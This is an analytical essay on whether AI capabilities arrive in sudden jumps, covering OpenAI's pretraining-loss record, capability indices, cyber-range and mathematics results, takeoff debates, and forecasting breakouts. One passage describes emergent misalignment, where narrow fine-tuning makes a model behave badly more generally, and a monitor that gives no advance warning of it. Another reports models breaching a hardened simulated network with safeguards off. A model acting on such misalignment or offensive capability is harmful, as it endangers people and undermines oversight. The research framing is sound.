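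Pachocki also linked certain levels of loss to new abilities. The levels below come from accounts of the post by Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, and 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*:

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
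| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown; OpenAI had extrapolated to this range |

Du and colleagues found that models of several sizes began to beat chance at the same loss. Pachocki's levels are not thresholds of this kind. He matched abilities to them after the models existed. The critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. The models also differed in much more than loss. GPT-4 reached 0.91 in early 2023, but OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, had a different kind of training.

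The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate. If the later rate continued, the loss of OpenAI's models would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

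The sevenfold figure depends on how one fits the earlier trend. METR gives a range of four to ten times across different fits, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier slope also averages two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fitted slope implies for all of 2022 to 2025, and then hardly moved.

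A drop in loss is also hard to convert into a gain in ability. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can foresee every token a programmer will type, and OpenAI does not know how low this floor is for its test data. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only a quarter if it were 0.30. According to 杨, Pachocki expects small drops near the floor to bring large gains in ability.

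### What changed in 2026

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing power kept growing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. Once pretraining worked at a larger scale, OpenAI could apply all the accumulated improvements at once and then train larger models in quick succession. The timing is plausible, since gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 and that the largest training runs take three or four months.

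GPT-4.5 supports this account. OpenAI released this larger model in February 2025, in the middle of the flat stretch, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So OpenAI could already reach a lower loss by training a bigger model, and part of the fall in 2026 only regained that level.

The fall also looks less extraordinary over a longer period. By Epoch AI's release dates, GPT-4 came out at most a year after GPT-3.5, so the loss was falling by at least 0.08 a year. A straight line through those two models would reach about 0.62 by late 2026, well below 0.76. Two points make a poor forecast, but the fall may be a return to an earlier path rather than the start of a permanently faster one.

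AI help with research is a weaker explanation for the start of the break. GPT-5.3 came out in February 2026, so OpenAI must have done much of the research behind it in 2025, with less capable AI. Pachocki writes that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, but he places a possible avalanche of fundamental advances in 2027. AI may well have helped with the later models of 2026 by writing code or running experiments, but the loss record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that help rather than from more compute and human research.

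The third possibility is that the measurement is misleading. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the held-out dataset is small. It is also unclear whether the record corrects for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer split the same code into 2 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well would have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its average loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.93. That would hide about ten months of progress at the earlier rate and could make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

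The fall could depend partly on the choice of test data. OpenAI tested its models only on code, so adding more code to the pretraining data might lower this loss without improving the models equally at everything else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data, among other things. He would also like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If OpenAI's compute rose steeply in 2026, the loss might follow one smooth curve on that graph, with no break.

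Data from a second company make it less likely that the trend break is purely an artefact. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

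Accumulated research and compute seem the best explanation for OpenAI's record. The change since February is a trend break in the fitted data, but less than a year of faster progress can't show that the faster pace will last. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the loss should start to fall more slowly once the accumulated improvements run out, and the change will look more like a jump spread over several releases.

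### Why the capability indices show no second break

If lower loss makes models more capable, the indices should have sped up in 2026 as well. METR sees no such break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index, which it published alongside the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Techkoll summarises an explanation that three of that update's authors proposed in a research note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long series of output tokens to work through a problem. Both tests and indices let models use many output tokens, so getting better at working through problems can raise a model's score while its loss stays the same.

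Among OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025, capability did not always track pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than neighbouring models but did not reason before answering, and Epoch AI scored it at 137, below the 142 of the earlier reasoning model o1. Kaplan similarly writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities at Anthropic while hardly changing the loss.

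This explains why the indices sped up in 2024 without a break in the loss. The hypothesis can explain 2026 only if gains from better use of output tokens slowed just as gains from lower loss sped up. Suppose an index was rising by 15 points a year, 3 from lower loss and 12 from better use of output tokens. If lower loss now contributes 10 points and the total is still 15, better use of output tokens must contribute only 5. That could happen if a company moved staff and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

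The tests may also be too easy to show the change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. When the best models complete nearly every task, further gains in ability add little to their scores, and estimates of their capability become less certain. An index could then stay on its old trend for a while after the models began improving faster.

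### Two cybersecurity results

Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on cybersecurity tests. The size of the lead is uncertain, but even the low end of the estimate puts the model ahead of trend. The review found a real gain in exploiting software flaws, while the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Because the estimate compares one model with a forecast, it describes a jump but cannot establish a trend break. In a trend break, later models would pull further and further ahead of the old trend instead of staying about seven months in front.

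Later models passed much harder tests, though on a different kind of scale. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

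The most abrupt-looking change, from no successes to success in every run, was on a pass-or-fail test, which doesn't measure partial progress. An attack on a network is a chain of steps, so, as with other long tasks, a modest gain in reliability per step can turn near-certain failure into regular success. The jump could therefore come from steady improvement in the steps, one new skill that the older model lacked, or both. A record of how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed would help distinguish these explanations.

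The test conditions limit how far the result applies to real attacks. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the gain matters in practice even if the underlying ability grew smoothly, because an attacker who gets all the way into a network can do far more damage than one who gets halfway.

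### Solved problems in mathematics

Mathematics had an even sharper change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved by mathematicians or AI systems. They resolved 32 in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI, compared with fewer than 32 in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

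The half-year brought more than three decades of progress at the historical rate, which was less than one solution a year (fewer than 32 in 34 years). The jump also does not depend on one easy type of solution. Counterexamples, often suggested to be AI's main strength, made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The number of solved problems can jump without an equally large jump in mathematical ability, because each problem is either solved or unsolved. Suppose that the difficulty of 100 problems follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and that AI's ability rises by one unit every six months. If it starts 2.5 units below the average problem, it can solve about 1 problem at first, 7 after six months, 31 after a year and 69 after 18 months. The number of new solutions in each half-year rises from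 6 to 24 to 38, although ability grows at a constant rate. The burst is larger still if nobody tries the famous problems until a capable model exists, because the model is then tried on the whole backlog at once.

The backlog also prevents this list from showing a lasting trend break. At 32 problems every six months, the other 68 would run out in about 13 months. A slowdown before then may only mean that the remaining problems are harder. Forecasters would learn more from the difficulty of newly solved problems, or from the computing power each solution takes, than from the number of solutions.

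## Whether jumps in training add up to jumps in AI capability

A model can learn a single skill abruptly in training while broad measures of AI capability rise fairly steadily. Whether such breakouts add up to a jump in overall capability depends on how skills combine and on whether developers build useful systems before an ability has fully developed.

### The seven cases compared

Fossils rarely reveal what changed inside a species during a plateau, so the table uses the bacteria to represent the biological record.

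| Case | What was optimized | What changed during the plateau | What ended it | Did a broader score stay smooth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations on neutral networks | Rate of reproduction | Genotypes drifted, often towards more robust ones | A rare mutation onto a fitter network | No, average fitness rose in steps |
| Bacteria that evolved citrate use | Growth in a flask | Earlier mutations made the trait easier to gain | A copied piece of DNA, then refinements | Yes, growth on glucose followed a power law |
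| Small neural networks | Training loss | Small weights aligned and grew | The weights became large enough to affect the output | Only when the task had many parts |
| Grokking and induction heads | Training loss | A general mechanism formed | Memorised answers faded, or two attention heads began to work together | No in grokking; mostly yes in pretraining |
| Emergent abilities | Pretraining loss | Errors per token fell | Enough steps were right, or a missing attention pattern formed | Usually |
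| Reinforcement learning | Reward for correct answers | Rare successes became more common | Successes were frequent enough to learn from | Yes, if difficulty rose in small steps |
| Frontier models | Loss, reward and commercial value | Unused research and computing power built up at OpenAI | Probably larger-scale pretraining | Yes in 2026, but growth had sped up in 2024 |

In most of these cases, scores that measured one thing moved in steps, while averages over many things moved smoothly. A grokking network learns only a single table of arithmetic, so a breakout in that skill shows up in its overall performance. A language model's pretraining loss covers so many skills that a breakout in most of them would barely change it.

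The plateaus have similar shapes but ended for different reasons, so what is true of one may not be true of another. A drifting population leaves its plateau when a lucky mutation arises, while the weights of a small network near a saddle point grow throughout the plateau. OpenAI's plateau probably ended when the company put two years of research to use.

### The argument in four premises

To get from these cases to sudden jumps in AI capability, one needs four premises:

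1. Optimization often produces plateaus and breakouts.
2. AI training is such a process for the abilities that matter.
3. The breakouts remain visible when many skills are averaged together.
4. Developers do not smooth the breakouts by building and selling intermediate systems.

If any of these is false, the cases give little reason to expect jumps. Jumps could still have other causes, such as a long gap between releases or a sudden increase in computing power.

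There is strong evidence that plateaus are common under certain conditions. Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Punctuated equilibrium as the default mode of evolution of large populations* that long waits near saddle points are normal when beneficial mutations are rare. But plateaus in neural networks often shrank or disappeared when researchers used larger starting weights, more data or a better mix of problems. Researchers also tend to study tasks with clear plateaus, so these cases do not show how common plateaus are across skills in general.

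There is less evidence about the abilities that matter most. The clearest breakouts involve copying text, arithmetic and puzzle programs, in models with at most 14 billion weights. None of the seven cases includes a training curve for an ability such as running a long software project. Reinforcement learning on hard problems is the closest match, because developers now rely on it heavily.

### Averaging and shared bottlenecks

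Suppose a test covers 1,000 equally weighted skills, and each skill switches instantly from 0 to 100 percent. Each switch raises the average score by 0.1 percentage points. If the switches happen independently at random moments over 100 weeks, there will be about ten a week, give or take three, and the average will climb by about one point a week. Halfway through, the average will probably be within three points of 50 percent. Its rise would look smooth even though every skill arrived abruptly. The quantization model explains smooth pretraining loss in the same way.

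Many useful tasks need several skills at once. A task that needs ten of these skills becomes possible only when the last one arrives. If a share t of all skills has arrived, the chance that a given set of ten is complete is about t¹⁰:

| Week | Skills present | Ten-skill tasks that are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 80 | 80% | 11% |
| 90 | 90% | 35% |
| 95 | 95% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

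Performance on a single task stays at failure for 91 weeks on average and then jumps to success, but the average over many tasks, each with its own set of ten skills, steepens towards the end without jumping. The average can jump only if many tasks lack the same final skill.

The size of that jump depends on how nearly complete the tasks are. Let s be the share of tasks that need the missing skill, and suppose that each of those tasks also needs m other skills, each of which is present with probability q. When the missing skill arrives, the average rises by

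s × qᵐ

If 30 percent of tasks need the skill and each also needs nine others, learning the skill raises the share of tasks a model can do by only 0.06 percentage points when the model has half of the other skills. The rise is 12 points when it has 90 percent of them and 27 points when it has 99 percent. A shared skill therefore causes a large jump only if the model learns it after most of the others.

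Abilities sometimes share a bottleneck. Disabling induction heads removed much of the in-context learning in small models. In the experiments with Qwen2.5, runs that had not learned the required answer format scored near zero on an exam covering 57 subjects. The best example among frontier models is probably training them to reason before they answer, which brought a one-off jump on three of Epoch AI's four capability measures. But the survey of more than 6,000 work tasks found mostly broad, gradual improvement, which would be surprising if progress on most tasks depended on the same missing skill.

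A shared bottleneck can also ease gradually. Nearly all long tasks depend on reliability at each step. If any mistake ruins a task, halving a small error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Steady gains in reliability would make longer tasks possible gradually rather than all at once, as METR's time horizons show.

So averaging probably hides most breakouts in a broad index. A steady index is much less reassuring about any one dangerous ability, which could appear suddenly while the index stays on trend.

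### Chimpanzees and humans

Human evolution is the best-known example of a possible bottleneck in general intelligence. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) points out that humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA and their lineages separated only a few million years ago. Yet only humans developed advanced technology. If small changes to a chimpanzee-like brain had such large effects, a few changes to an AI system might have large effects too.

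Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but size alone probably does not explain the difference in ability. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argues that if enlarging the brain of an early human relative had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, because the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, but the difference in ability between them is far smaller.

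How sudden the change was depends on the timescale. Seven million years is 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when many animal groups first appeared. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, although Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison forced. But seven million years was also hundreds of thousands of generations. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that this was enough time for many complex adaptations, so the gap could be the sum of a cascade of improvements rather than the effect of one final piece. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* favours the cascade, but he called the evidence only a light suggestion and said it might not apply to AI at all.

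The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and that skill at science or technology, which would have made them useful, contributed little to either. As Astral Codex Ten quotes him, evolution "changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing" but can change very quickly on others. AI developers, by contrast, optimize for usefulness. If a simple change would make their product much better, they will probably find it early, before much unused potential builds up.

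Based on this view, Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would therefore average about 19 percent a year for four years before it reached 100 percent. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gives a faster transition a probability of about one third.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an annotated discussion between the two, Yudkowsky argues that what evolution selected for matters little here. Evolution produced humans by adding a small number of genes to an ape, so small changes with very wide effects must exist, and AI developers may find them too. He also denies that a system with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. For example, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane were not slower aeroplanes. Regulation may also keep intermediate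 AI systems out of use, in which case they would do little to make AI's effects on the world more gradual.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned two assumptions in Christiano's reply. The first is that human abilities would have developed much less abruptly if evolution had selected for culture all along. The second is that developers will continually pursue every simple change that makes AI much more useful. Ngo gave the first a probability of roughly 50 percent and the second roughly 30 percent.

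Small improvements in copying accuracy may make culture much more useful, whatever evolution selects for. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the first failure comes after 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. Raising p from 90 to 95 percent doubles that average from 10 to 20. A species might therefore gain little from culture until its other abilities are good enough for accurate copying. However, some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills passed on could still grow gradually.

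Ngo also doubts that developers are so thorough. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after a 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, criticised an early version. If computing power grows while a good idea goes unnoticed, the idea may have a much larger effect once someone tries it. Developers also train models on what they can measure and hope that other abilities follow. GPT-3, for instance, learned arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. By Christiano's own reasoning, abilities that nobody directly optimizes could change abruptly.

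The training experiments suggest that choosing the right target is not enough to make progress smooth. In the sorting puzzles, the success rate stayed near zero for hundreds of steps and then rose sharply, even though training by then rewarded the ability the researchers wanted. The bacteria evolved to use citrate much sooner under direct selection, but this does not show that the change was more gradual. Keeping the gaps between easy and hard problems small did more to smooth learning than choosing the right target.

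Christiano's argument works best where there is a market for partly capable systems. Customers will pay for a coding assistant that completes only half its tasks, so developers have a reason to improve it at every stage. An attack that gets halfway into a secure network is worth much less to the attacker, so there is less reason to expect a series of gradually improving products.

OpenAI's recent history partly supports both sides. Its pretraining loss hardly moved for almost three years and then fell quickly, possibly an example of the neglected potential Ngo describes. But reasoning models kept improving in the meantime, and the broad capability indices did not speed up again when the loss began to fall. A company with several ways to improve its products can make steady progress even if one of them stalls.

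### Jumps in the history of technology

Supporters of gradual progress also point out that most technologies improve steadily. The main evidence comes from AI Impacts, which investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. An advance counted as a substantial discontinuity if it came at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and as a large one if at least 100 years ahead. The researchers called a discontinuity robust if, in their subjective judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to stand out.

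| | All substantial | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events caused all 14 of the large, robust discontinuities. The events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. On average, such discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in a trend.

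About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had a large, robust discontinuity. The researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to have one, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general. They also warn that some of the data are unreliable. For some trends they covered only a limited period and may have missed discontinuities outside it.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24 percent) had a big discontinuity and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8 percent. He rounded this to 10. His sample is less biased, but he relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement. A commenter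 who had worked on AI Impacts' investigation noted that it covered eight of the same technologies and found discontinuities in only three, whereas Sempere thought a big discontinuity was plausible in seven of the eight.

Some of the historical jumps came from bottlenecks like the missing tenth skill. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes gained speed and range for years while ships still held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Planes could not compete for that record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. In 1919 one made the crossing without stopping, about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. The record jumped because it now reflected years of earlier progress in aeroplane speed.

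Jumps were also more common in single features than in overall value. The 16 measures of product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight but were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. This pattern fits Christiano's view that what people optimize for improves more smoothly. However, only three measures tracked overall value, which was especially hard to measure.

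AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity is too high for AI. On METR's older trend of one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply a model's time horizon by more than 100,000. Even a one-year jump would more than triple it, which could matter a great deal for safety. A commenter on Sempere's post considered a secret AI project with a trillion-dollar budget, 10,000 times the cost of projects at the time. The commenter calculated that it would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power, which AI Impacts would not have counted as a discontinuity.

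The historical record may be more informative about what follows a jump. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

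### Punctuated equilibrium in the AI industry

Some writers describe the whole history of AI as punctuated equilibrium. *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026) divides that history into eras that begin with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the popularisation of backpropagation (a method for calculating how each weight affects the loss) in 1986, the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017. It counts GPT-3, ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as smaller transitions, and calls the evidence for punctuated equilibrium strong.

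These events were important, but there is only weak evidence that they were sudden jumps in capability. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image-recognition errors, although that trend covered only two years. GPT-3 had ten times as many weights as the largest earlier language model, but commenters on Sempere's post noted that its loss seemed to follow the existing trend. ChatGPT mainly increased the number of people using language models. The rise of reasoning models did coincide with a trend break, as progress sped up on several measures.

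The paper acknowledges that its scheme is retrospective and that its boundaries involve judgement. It also says that transitions have become more frequent, since its three most recent ones are only two years apart. But people remember recent events in more detail, so a list made in 2026 would probably include more of them even if the pace had not changed.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) starts from a more testable definition, in which performance levels persist for a comparatively long time and are interrupted by concentrated advances. Anyone who applies this definition has to specify what they are measuring, on which benchmark and over what time intervals. The paper also draws on research into industries, such as Anderson and Tushman's 1990 account of how a breakthrough leads to competition between designs and then to small improvements on the winner. That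 cycle does not depend on companies being similar to species.

Scores on individual AI benchmarks sometimes plateau for long periods. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found three patterns in computer vision and language processing: continuous growth, growth followed by a halt, and stagnation followed by a burst. But it notes that scores can stagnate because researchers have lost interest or the maximum has been reached, not only because the technology has stopped improving. A burst may therefore only mean that researchers have returned to a neglected benchmark.

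The biological analogy fails in several ways. The small populations in Eldredge and Gould's theory evolve in isolation, but AI companies copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and can combine ideas from separate lines of research. They also choose what to improve and can change direction when progress stalls, whereas mutations occur regardless of what a population needs.

Most importantly, the AI industry has not had the long periods of stasis that the theory was meant to explain. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose both in the two years before the 2024 speed-up and after it. That record looks more like a rising trend that became steeper than an equilibrium interrupted by bursts.

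## How much warning a plateau can give

A score can stay flat whether a breakout is steadily approaching or could come at any moment. Warning is possible only if something measurable changes as the breakout gets closer.

### Blind search and steady growth

A population searching for a rare exit has a memoryless wait, while the small weights of a network near a saddle point grow steadily. Repeated runs can help show which process is at work. Among 30 memoryless waits with the same average, the shortest is typically about a thirtieth of that average and the longest about four times it, a ratio of more than 100. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random seeds. The models gained the same ability after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, a ratio of 1.31. Blind search alone can't easily explain so narrow a range.

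A more direct test is to copy a network halfway through its plateau and continue training each copy on different random examples. If the search is blind, the copies will take as long on average to leave the plateau as a new run would, but if the network has been making steady progress, they will take about half as long. Lenski's group ran a similar test on evolution by restarting populations from frozen bacteria.

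Even with steady growth, the timing of a breakout is somewhat uncertain. Some of the million sparse-parity runs by Barak and colleagues took far longer than the typical run.

In sparse parity and modular addition, the solution clearly grows during the plateau, while reinforcement learning is closer to blind search until the model first succeeds. OpenAI's plateau in pretraining loss fits neither description. The best early evidence that it was about to end would probably have been the company's research results and plans.

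### Forecasting individual training runs

Howe tested whether an internal precursor could predict when each of 30 two-layer transformers would learn induction, the copying of patterns from earlier in a text. The transformers learned an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe counted a transformer as having learned induction once repetition lowered its loss by a set amount in two consecutive tests.

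The precursor was a previous-token head, which supplies information to an induction head. An alarm went off when a head in the first layer attended strongly enough to the previous token. The transformers gained the ability in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median alarm came 975 steps before the ability, about 15 percent of the training up to that point.

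A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well. But its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe gave it the best threshold in hindsight, so it mostly detected breakouts that were already under way. A high correlation therefore does not mean that a signal gives useful warning.

The same problem affects a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly more generally. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that the monitor's median lead was zero. The alarm came early in 4 runs, on time in 16 and late in 4. Such a monitor could still be useful for stopping a run, but it does not forecast misalignment.

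### False alarms

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on the same language without repetition, so they had nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, too few for the induction mechanism. The precursor gave no false alarms in the ten runs without repetition. Attending to the previous token was useful only for copying in that language, so the previous-token head never formed.

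Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helped to predict the next one even without repetition. Previous-token heads formed for this different reason, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs where induction was impossible. A precursor that is necessary for an ability may also serve other purposes, so its presence does not prove that the ability will develop.

Requiring both a previous-token head and some early improvement on repeated text in the same test solved the problem. The new alarm gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 normal runs, it ranked the arrival times in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all the experiments, the appropriate alarm never went off in 33 blocked runs, but this is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 percent.

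### When the training method changes

The first version of the forecast added 975 steps to the time of the alarm. The ability appeared within the forecast's 300-step interval in 10 of 10 new runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. But halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

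A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after 84 percent of the time needed to gain the ability. After an alarm at step 5,000, the rule would therefore predict the ability at about step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed this range in advance and tested it at a new learning rate, and all five runs fell within it. Nobody knows why the fraction is about 84 percent or whether it would be similar for other abilities.

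Signals of grokking were less robust. Howe analysed 466 grokking runs, including some in which researchers had directly controlled the size of the weights. The overall size of the weights gave useful warning in ordinary runs, but the median warning fell to zero in the altered runs. A forecast that combined several measures gave 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs, but it also failed when the training changed. Another measure appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but new tests showed that it had mostly detected the researchers' intervention.

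The results for induction are strong evidence that forecasts of individual runs are possible, but they cover one ability in very small networks. Researchers already knew the mechanism behind induction and could build runs in which it was impossible. A frontier developer may have only one run of a given size and no known precursor for the ability it is worried about. In OLMo 2, a public model family, the previous-token head was present after 1 billion tokens, while induction was first visible at the 21-billion-token checkpoint. But public model families usually include only one run per configuration, too few to test whether a precursor predicts differences between runs.

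Nearly all evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers usually study the finished mechanism and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Howe's tests on new runs are an exception.

### Fine-tuning as an early indicator

Another approach is to fine-tune a weaker model on the task and see whether it learns. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than they otherwise would, and at a still higher loss when they are given more task examples.

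Snell and colleagues used this shift to predict when models would succeed without fine-tuning. They described the score as

score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and A and B set the slope and the starting level. The score begins to rise when L falls below E(D). They fitted

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

to results with different amounts of data, where k, α and C are constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt.

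They fitted the curves to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and tested the predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion. The lead is the compute needed for the first model above chance, divided by the compute behind the best model used in the forecast:

| Test | Lead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, grammatical judgements | 2.3 times |
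| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

A prediction counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. That is a fairly wide margin, since the loss on OpenAI's own code fell by only 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although losses on different texts are not directly comparable. Researchers can also predict much further ahead on tasks where models already beat chance. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted performance on such tasks from models with a thousandth of the compute.

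They also forecast how large a LLaMA 2 model would have to be to begin succeeding on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model in the series, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16 percent of them. They predicted a threshold of about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this at the time, and a proper test would require a larger model trained on the same data. Two years later, Barez and colleagues still described forecasting of safety-relevant abilities as underdeveloped.

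If a model shows a dangerous skill after fine-tuning, that is an early indicator, but the danger may also already exist, because anyone with access to the weights and suitable examples could fine-tune the model the same way. Failure is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning on a small dataset may not teach a model to combine the many skills that a long project requires.

### Critical slowing down

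Ecologists and climate researchers have a warning sign for tipping points, called critical slowing down, that does not require knowing the specific mechanism. For example, as nutrients build up in a clear lake and bring it closer to turning murky, the lake recovers more slowly from small disturbances such as storms.

Let x be the lake's distance from its normal state. A simple model is

dx = −αx dt + σ dW

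where α is the rate of recovery and σ dW represents random disturbances of strength σ. Recovery removes variance at a rate of 2α times the current variance, while disturbances add σ², so the two balance at

variance = σ²/(2α)

Researchers look for a rise in both the variance and the correlation between successive measurements. The correlation between measurements taken a time t apart is e^(−αt). If α falls from 1 to 0.1 per week, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation between one week and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

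These signs should appear when conditions slowly make a stable state less stable. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) distinguishes this from tipping caused by random disturbances and tipping caused by conditions that change too fast for the system to follow. A large enough disturbance can tip a system that is still fairly stable, with no slowdown in recovery beforehand. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, add that even a genuine signal does not show exactly when the change will happen. Some systems recover faster as they approach a transition.

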